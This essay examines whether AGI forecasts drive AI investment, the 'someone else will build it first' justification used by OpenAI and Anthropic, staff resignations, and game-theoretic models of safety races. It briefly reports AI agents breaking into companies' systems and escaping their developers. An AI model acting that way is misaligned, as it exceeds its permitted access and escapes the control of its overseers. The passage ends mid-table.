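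The economist Caleb Maresca has built models in which advanced AI can raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that if people expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control, they rush to build up wealth beforehand and interest rates rise. In his 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If the approach of AGI could push rates either up or down, low rates are much weaker evidence that investors don't expect it soon.

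Even if the fall in yields is real, it hardly affects the build-out. Corporate bond yields moved much like government bond yields, so borrowing became slightly cheaper. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves about $300 million a year on the $296 billion that technology companies borrowed in 2026. The study also measures the effect of new models, which investors could try for themselves, not the effect of what company leaders said about AGI.

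### How share prices respond to models and to talk

Around the same releases, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies with each other and found that, around 29 model releases, the shares that had been most sensitive to AI did better than the least sensitive ones. Both results can be true, since investors can move money between companies without lifting the whole market.

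The best-known market reaction to a model was the fall in Nvidia's shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests and had reportedly cost under $6 million to train. A week after the release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). R1 suggested that AI was advancing quickly and that China was close behind, as people who warn of a race had been saying. But it also suggested that developers might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. A closer race therefore doesn't automatically help the companies that supply it, though in this case the large firms went on to spend more.

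*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Nvidia's 17% share price fall came mostly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Investors may have responded to the discussion of R1 as much as to R1 itself. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, a competing Chinese developer, fell by 35.1%. According to the study, so much other news arrived in both periods that the falls do not even set an upper limit on the models' effect on share prices.

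Talk can also move share prices when no new model has been released. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an imaginary memo from June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. US shares fell as the memo spread, and some people blamed it. In September AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had supported. Nvidia lost about 3%, its competitor AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

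If a call to slow down makes AI shares fall, investors must think that leaders' words can affect spending. But the effect didn't last. Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* reported that Nvidia's shares were at record levels within weeks, helped by a plan to buy back $150 billion of them. The four big spenders' total spending forecast for 2026 barely changed between July ($720–745 billion) and October ($720–740 billion). Microsoft's forecast fell by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Long contracts make a quick change in spending unlikely anyway. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

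The most direct evidence that talk attracts money comes from China and concerns ordinary claims about AI. The number of companies on China's domestic stock exchanges that mentioned AI in their quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026). *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared what such companies said about AI with what they invested in it. After companies exaggerated, their share prices rose, but the gains reversed after six to twelve months. Short-term investors bought in response to the claims, while long-term institutions recognized the exaggeration and sold. A frontier company forecasting AGI differs from a manufacturer exaggerating its use of AI, but investors in both have to judge claims they cannot easily check.

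### Deep hype, or revenue?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a theory of how talk could attract money for many years. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon either works or disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can test it now. Its vagueness appeals to many kinds of investor, and a company can change its plans after a setback without giving up the vision. Fear of missing out hurries investors. Their money pays for research that makes the promised technology more likely, which makes the promise more believable.

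That last step is plausible for AI, because money buys computing power, which makes AI more capable. A forecast that helps a company raise $50 billion may therefore help to make itself true. The rest of the theory fits some leaders better than others. Zuckerberg gives no date for "personal superintelligence", but Hassabis's latest forecast will be plainly wrong if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. In *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time* (June 2026), the technology writer Alberto argued that the story that AGI is near has "a fleeting shelf life" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had to go public before it expired, although he thinks their leaders believe it. A company that could rely on deep hype would have had less need to hurry. The theory is also hard to test, since Belsunces Gonçalves does not estimate how much investment there would have been without the promises.

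The rival explanation is that investors are responding to sales and to what AI can already do. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48%, and Nvidia's revenue rose by 65% in its last financial year. Shareholders have also reacted badly when companies spent more cash than they brought in. Alphabet's shares fell by 13% after its October results, which showed negative cash flow and slower growth in search. Microsoft's cash flow was still positive, and its shares barely moved.

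Valuations of listed companies also suggest that AGI talk has not carried investors away. In early November the S&P 500's technology companies traded at 17.1 times their expected profits for the next year, down from over 32 in October 2025, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). The whole index traded at 17.9 times. Investors who expected these technology companies to own AGI within three years would surely have paid more for them than for the average company. Investors did pay far more for Anthropic, whose valuation in May was many times its revenue, but its revenue was also growing far faster.

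But revenue depends partly on talk. Anthropic and OpenAI are large customers of the cloud companies, and they have paid their bills partly with money from investors who hoped for AGI. Some of those investors are also their suppliers. Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI, and in September Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*. Part of today's apparent demand for AI may therefore reflect what investors believed a year or two ago. That part should shrink as Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from their own customers.

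Talk most clearly helps companies raise money when they have nothing else to show investors, but the sums are comparatively small. The start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent raised $700 million between them, about a thousandth of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were once in a similar position, so early talk may have mattered a great deal by keeping them funded until they had products to sell.

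### What would separate talk from results

Forecasts, new models and funding rounds tend to arrive together. In 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, raised money in May and called for a way to pause AI development in June. Someone who invested in May could have been responding to the model, to Anthropic's sales or to its forecasts of powerful AI. Rapid progress alone would also produce forecasts, new models and funding rounds together, because it makes leaders more optimistic, products more useful and investors more willing to pay.

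The September fall in AI shares is also hard to attribute to a single piece of news. Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, reports of Anthropic's second profitable quarter followed on Sunday, and around the same time Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. Monday's share prices reflected all of this news. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell by 11%, probably more because of OpenAI's delay than because of Amodei's essay.

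Minute-by-minute prices would help if a leader changed a forecast unexpectedly during trading hours, with no product or results to announce. Researchers could also apply the Chinese method to American companies, scoring what each one says about AGI and checking whether it raises more money than others with similar sales and models. An experiment could give professional investors the same accounts, adding a chief executive's forecast of AGI by 2028 to half of the copies. Any difference in what the two groups offered to invest would be due to the forecast.

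The most useful evidence about the largest firms would be the demand forecasts that boards saw before they approved new data centres. AGI talk added little to the spending if ordinary cloud growth alone justified it, but mattered a great deal if the spending made sense only with superintelligence in three years or a rival about to take the whole market. Companies rarely publish such forecasts, though a court could order a company to hand them over if shareholders sued over a failed investment.

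## Does "someone else will build it first" justify building it?

Fear of a rival can make it sensible for a company to build more data centres, but it is harder to see how it could justify building a technology that the company's own leaders think might kill everyone. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists three reasons why worried companies carry on. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they fear that someone less responsible will build it first. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that only the fear that someone else will build superintelligence first could justify trying to build it now. He did not think that better medicine or economic growth could currently justify the risk.

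The justification depends on four claims:

- Someone will build the technology anyway.
- A new developer will not make the others hurry or take more risks.
- The new developer would be safer than whoever would otherwise get there first.
- It can remain safer while it competes.

People have used the argument that someone else will build AGI first to defend founding OpenAI and Anthropic, keeping America ahead of China, and refusing to slow down alone. The argument can be sound, but only if a newcomer does little to make its rivals more dangerous. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that newcomers make their rivals hurry.

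### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a non-profit "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay its researchers as a start-up would. The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

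Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk distrusted the people in charge. He testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page's remark may have been a good reason to worry about Google, but it was not evidence that Musk and Altman would do better.

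OpenAI's founders did plan safeguards. In the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and having the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. In its draft announcement, OpenAI stressed that it had no financial obligations to distract it.

Within two years the founders no longer trusted one another with AGI. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they thought the company structure under discussion would let Musk create one. They also told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted that the prospect of making money in two or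 three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk left in 2018 and later started xAI, another competitor.

OpenAI's founders were confident that they were the right people to build AGI, but they later came to doubt each other, so their confidence was a poor guide. This doesn't prove that Google would have been a safer sole developer.

### Whether it makes a difference who does it

Philosophers had examined this kind of reasoning long before Altman used it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not be doing this research, but says that if he refuses, someone equally good will take the job. Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that this excuse could sometimes work. But he thought people relied on it too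 readily because they overlooked side effects, such as the influence of one person's choice on others.

Glover also attacked the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next day, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No single bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, a company that brings AGI forward by only a few weeks cannot ignore the harm, because several companies doing the same could cut the time available to make AI safe by months.

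Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and push the research further. Accepting would therefore improve the outcome, which is what Anthropic says about its own work on AI. Williams argued that this does not settle what George should do, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. George need not abandon his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans would make that useful.

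Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Two AI companies that each cite the other as the reason for racing are in a similar position, at least if both would stop together.

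The scientist's excuse also depends on someone equally good being available. AI companies have long behaved as if the best researchers were very hard to replace. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and that Google was paying another, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Sutskever wrote that same week that the main obstacle to building AI was a lack of key ideas, and that top people produced those ideas. Most of these people would have worked on AI somewhere even without OpenAI, so OpenAI may have moved talent around more than it added to the supply. But a researcher whom several companies are competing to hire cannot easily claim that the work would go just as fast without them.

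### Careful developers at the frontier

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员* (2026), and they started Anthropic in 2021. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others. The company calls this a bet, and concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

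Altman's email was about who would build AGI first. Anthropic's supporters also explain how a careful company could help without winning. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, described three ways in an interview with Wiblin in July 2025. The company can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, and tell the world what the most powerful models can do. All three work better for a company with leading models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Fortune in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

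That belief can weaken the caution it is supposed to protect. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier was desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

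DoNews' *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (2026) summarises the rest of Zarkesh's argument, which he calls the paradox of competitive altruism. The surer a company is that it is good for the world, the more its lead seems like a moral duty, and the harder it becomes to accept a safety decision that might put that lead at risk. The company also has a reason to think badly of its competitors. When OpenAI published data from the main phase of training its models, Zarkesh says, Anthropic was more inclined to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate, because if OpenAI was serious about safety, Anthropic would have had to ask whether its own acceleration was doing any good.

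Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with doing important safety research, letting in outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next model. Carlsmith notes evidence that some early investors thought Anthropic had committed itself to not pushing the frontier. He believes the company's reluctance was real, because it took costly steps to hold back, and he distinguishes giving up a sincere intention from breaking a promise. That distinction matters for judging Anthropic's honesty, but less for the race argument, which depends on the company staying careful under pressure, whatever it originally promised.

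The pressure is also greater now, because Anthropic could hardly pay for its long-term computing contracts if it fell far behind. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### What a careful company changes

Suppose AGI has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if a careful company stays out of the race. If the company enters, it has a 30% chance of winning, and in that case the risk is 10%. If a rival wins instead, and the rivals have behaved as they would have anyway, the risk is still 20%. The total risk therefore falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17%.

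But another competitor may make the rivals hurry. The benefit shrinks quickly as their risk goes up.

| Rivals' risk once the careful company has entered | Total risk | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.0% | 3.0 points lower |
| 22% | 18.4% | 1.6 points lower |
| 24.3% | 20.0% | None |
| 25% | 20.5% | 0.5 points higher |

In general, if a careful company has a chance *q* of winning, and the risk is *R* without it and *c* if it wins, then entering lowers the total risk only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than *q*(*R* − *c*)/(1 − *q*). With the numbers above, the limit is about 4.3 percentage points. If the company had only a 10% chance of winning, the limit would be 1.1 points. A careful company that is unlikely to win therefore has a weak case for racing, unless it helps in some other way, so a company that believes the argument has a further reason to stay at the frontier.

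The other claims matter just as much. In the case where the rivals' risk rises to 22% and the total falls to 18.4%, the benefit disappears if competition also makes the careful company cut corners, raising its own risk from 10% to a little over 15%. The benefit also disappears if there was originally an 8% chance that the world would hold off building AGI until it was safe, and the new company's arrival ends that chance. The risk without the company would then have been 92% of 20%, which is also 18.4%. Someone who justifies building AGI by saying that it is coming anyway may therefore need to be very sure that it is.

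The effect on total risk also depends on which rival the newcomer displaces. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win, one with a 12% risk and the other with a 28% risk, so the average is again 20%. If competition itself doesn't change these risks, a newcomer that takes its whole 30% chance of winning from the more dangerous rival lowers the total risk to 14.6%. Taking it from the safer rival lowers the total only to 19.4%. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where they were among the people most worried about safety. Their departure may have made OpenAI less careful as well as less likely to win.

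These percentages are invented, and they leave out some of what Anthropic hopes to do. If rivals copy its safety measures and their risk falls to 18%, the total falls to 15.6%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a careful company affects its rivals more by setting an example or by competing with them.

A lower total risk would not answer Williams's objection either. In the example, the careful company has a 3% chance of winning and then causing the catastrophe itself, and the people who bear that risk never agreed to it. Carlsmith accepts this point even though he went to work for Anthropic. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

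### Did the newcomers speed up their rivals?

OpenAI drove up pay for AI researchers. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and told his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency". These emails are good evidence that fear of DeepMind drove OpenAI, but they contain little about whether a similar fear drove DeepMind's research, which began five years before OpenAI launched.

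The evidence from 2022 is stronger. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had mostly kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, Google's management declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic probably helped speed up the release of ChatGPT without meaning to. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread at OpenAI that autumn, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If so, Anthropic made a rival hurry even while holding back its own product, which counts against the idea that a company can be at the frontier without affecting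 how fast others go.

OpenAI likely brought AGI closer, though nobody can say by how much. ChatGPT's success drew in money and customers, which paid for larger models at every company. But its earlier release does not necessarily mean an earlier AGI, because Google might have launched a chatbot within a year or two anyway, and it had the researchers and computing power to make rapid progress by itself. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly but had more control over the field, and Altman and Musk were trying to prevent that control.

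OpenAI was meant to provide an alternative to Google, but it also contributed to a race with several more entrants. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after breaking with OpenAI. A founder deciding whether to start a careful company should consider that the company's staff may leave to start companies of their own.

Zarkesh thinks the effect has continued. He argues that Anthropic's work at the frontier sped up the race, and that competition with it may have pushed OpenAI and Google to focus more on recursive self-improvement. He saw Anthropic from the inside but not OpenAI or Google, so he is inferring their motives.

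Even Karnofsky told Wiblin that AI progress would slow if Anthropic dropped out, mainly because many people who now work on making models more capable would stop doing so. He would welcome slower progress, but he expects the slowdown to be small and the loss of a careful company to matter more. Wiblin acknowledges in his introduction that Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives Karnofsky a large financial stake.

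Carlsmith and Zarkesh have each considered what the world would be like without Anthropic. Carlsmith thought it would be worse, though he warned that the comparison is misleading unless it includes what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have made OpenAI or Google safer, or worked in government. Zarkesh, after almost two years at Anthropic, was no longer confident that the world was better off with it. They broadly agree about how Anthropic might do good and how it might do harm, but they weigh the two differently.

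### A democracy rather than China

In the national version of the argument, the rival is China rather than Google. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further in September, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios.

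How close China is and what its government wants are separate questions, and even the most alarming answers to them justify less than people claim. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, China would still face OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Fear of China is an argument against all American companies halting at once, but it does little to explain why any one of them must beat the others.

American companies may also be helping Chinese ones keep up. Zarkesh suggests that Anthropic's advances may have sped up Chinese AI through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation, slower progress in America would slow them down too.

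Bessent's version also accounts for only one danger, that China gets ahead. If nothing else matters once that happens, then staying in front would justify almost any risk of losing control of American AI. But an AI that escaped human control could harm Americans whichever country built it, so the national argument has to weigh the two dangers against each other.

### No company can slow down alone

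By September 2026 company leaders were saying that slower progress would be good. Amodei, who had called a substantial slowdown untenable eight months earlier, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting him, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes.

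Amodei may have had good reasons to change his mind, since AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer. But his call for a slowdown makes it harder to defend racing by claiming that a slowdown is impossible. The leaders now relied on the narrower claim that no company could safely slow down alone. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also feared that agreeing to slow down together might break competition law.

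Karnofsky had offered the best defence of continuing alone a year earlier. He accepts that when everyone would prefer to stop, as with littering, people should act as they would want others like them to act, but he denies that AI is such a case. Too many developers do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, he told Wiblin, and if Anthropic withdrew they would say, "This is awesome!" Carlsmith makes a similar point in reply to the idea that a company should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so they would not match one company's restraint.

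This is a good answer to Parfit if it describes the other developers correctly. It was easier to believe when Karnofsky gave it in July 2025. By the following autumn, the heads of four leading developers had said they favoured slowing down. Some of them may not have meant it, and others had not joined them. But if most of the leading companies would slow down together, then they keep racing largely because they have failed to coordinate, an explanation Karnofsky rejected.

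A company that makes the narrower claim, that it continues only because others will not stop, should also want rules that make everyone stop, including itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can reasonably oppose a badly written bill. But if it opposes most binding rules while saying it cannot act alone, it helps preserve the conditions it uses to justify continuing.

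Two decisions suggest that a frontier company can give up some speed without waiting for everyone else, though one company's caution may do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI paused part of its development work after its agents escaped in the summer, and in early December Amodei announced several steps to slow the development of Anthropic's next model.

History gives some support to the view that the whole field could hold back. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the commentator natezsharpe collects examples of restraint. Rival superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and weapons of mass destruction in orbit in 1967. In 1975, a treaty against biological weapons came into force, and biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA after pausing some experiments. Many countries later banned human cloning.

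Most of these examples are weaker than they look, as natezsharpe partly acknowledges. The superpowers continued testing nuclear weapons underground. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the treaty. None of the banned activities was expected to be as profitable as AI, and inspectors can detect a nuclear explosion more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. The most ambitious proposal of the nuclear age, a 1946 United States offer to place atomic weapons under international control, failed within a year.

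Governments and scientists have sometimes held back from technologies that somebody wanted to develop. This record does not show that the world would manage to restrain AI, but it makes "almost definitely not" sound too confident. In the worked example, an 8% chance of restraint was enough to cancel the benefit of a careful newcomer.

### Should worried staff leave?

Employees face the same argument about their own jobs, and several answered it publicly in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic before resigning in September. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

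Coxon's main objection was that people justified the gamble too easily. He argued that trying to solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend) at racing speed should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path. He also thought a private company should not make that choice for everyone. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected the pressure to lead to cut corners, and said there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He gave up Anthropic shares that would have become his two months later, but still held shares in OpenAI.

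Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported much of what Coxon had said and stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He later added that he thought the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

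Both men therefore think that the danger is grave and that nobody has solved it. Their different jobs may explain some of their disagreement about what to do. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he took a little effort out of the race. Hubinger works on making them safe, and if he left, Anthropic would probably train its next model on much the same schedule but with less safety expertise. A year earlier, Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone he thought was doing good at Anthropic.

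Bengio thinks safety-minded staff should leave frontier AI companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter published on 8 October, he rejected both the claim that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, the careful company in the worked example has no safety advantage, and any extra competition it causes only adds to the risk.

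He conceded that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. This is a serious problem for Hubinger's position, because a safety technique that makes a model behave better also makes it easier to sell. A researcher can therefore reduce the danger of each model and still help the company build the next one sooner. Carlsmith answers that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to strengthen it by default, but that a particular person's work can do more good than harm. Research that exposes a danger and gives regulators a reason to act is easier to defend than research that mainly removes an obstacle to release.

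Bengio has an interest too, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people he was addressing. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. The people who stay have a larger financial interest in disagreeing with him. By the time he repeated his appeal in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), Anthropic's share sale had made many of its employees millionaires.

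A company can usually replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace hundreds at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Karnofsky predicted that even if everyone who thought AI was very dangerous left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would attract the money and much of the talent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, has since written that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which is a reason to doubt Karnofsky's prediction. If that is true across the industry, the people most likely to join a mass resignation on principle would include some of the hardest to replace.

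But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and few people have followed Coxon. The Irish Times reported that some of his former colleagues and employees at other companies pressed their executives for a pause instead. They can threaten to leave only while they still work there, and the threat is credible only if some of them would really go.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a group that tests the leading companies' models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. At METR he can study dangerous models without helping a company build them, but only to the extent that the companies give METR access.

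## When does competition make developers take more risk?

Benton complains that competition leads every frontier company to neglect safety. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have long analyzed this problem. A developer has reason to cut safety when that greatly improves its chance of winning and when it sees a rival's win as very bad. But if cutting safety is dangerous enough, even selfish rivals do better by being careful, provided each trusts the other to be careful too.

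### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI. Each values winning safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win seems as bad as a catastrophe.

If both companies are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts safety, it always wins, but the risk rises to 30%. If both cut safety, the risk is also 30% and each again has an even chance of winning.

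| Who cuts safety | Value to the company | At *e* = 0.2 | At *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × (1 − *e*/2) | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Only the company | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only its rival | 0.7 × (1 − *e*) | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.7 × (1 − *e*/2) | 0.63 | 0.42 |

At *e* = 0.2, a company that expects its rival to be careful gets 0.81 by being careful too and only 0.70 by cutting safety. If it expects the rival to cut safety, it does better by cutting as well. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone: both are careful, or both cut safety. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt.

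At *e* = 0.8, each company does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut safety and get 0.42 each, although they would have got 0.54 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but do worse if both betray than if both stay silent.

The switch comes at *e* ≈ 0.44 and requires no change in the technology, so talk that makes a rival's victory sound intolerable can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Such talk does harm even if *e* stays below 0.44, because a company then needs to be surer that its rival will be careful before it should be careful itself. It needs to be at least 39% sure at *e* = 0.2 and 88% sure at *e* = 0.4.

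Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. If cutting safety raised the risk to 50% instead of 30%, the switch would not come until *e* ≈ 0.89. A leader who warns about both the technology and the rival therefore encourages both caution and risk-taking.

Some leaders have described their situation as a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would want to keep going even if it knew that its rivals would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis saying in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

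In the two-company game, somebody builds AGI even when both companies are careful. The results change if restraint means that nobody builds it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives this outcome a value of 0. Winning has a value of *W*, a catastrophe has a value of −*D*, and a side that builds AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. A mutual pause is then stable if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable when the risk is above 10%.

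This condition does not depend on how much each side fears losing, because nobody loses if both sides pause, and a side that builds alone cannot lose the race. Hostile talk therefore can't turn this version into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still make a pause harder to reach by increasing that fear. Suppose the risk is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% sure.

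### More rivals, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. The teams value the outcomes as in the two-company game. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

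In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return, it accepts an extra *ε* chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

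*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level, unless the teams were at total safety to begin with.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when *μ* = 1. At this value, the largest possible capability gap between two teams equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

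| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
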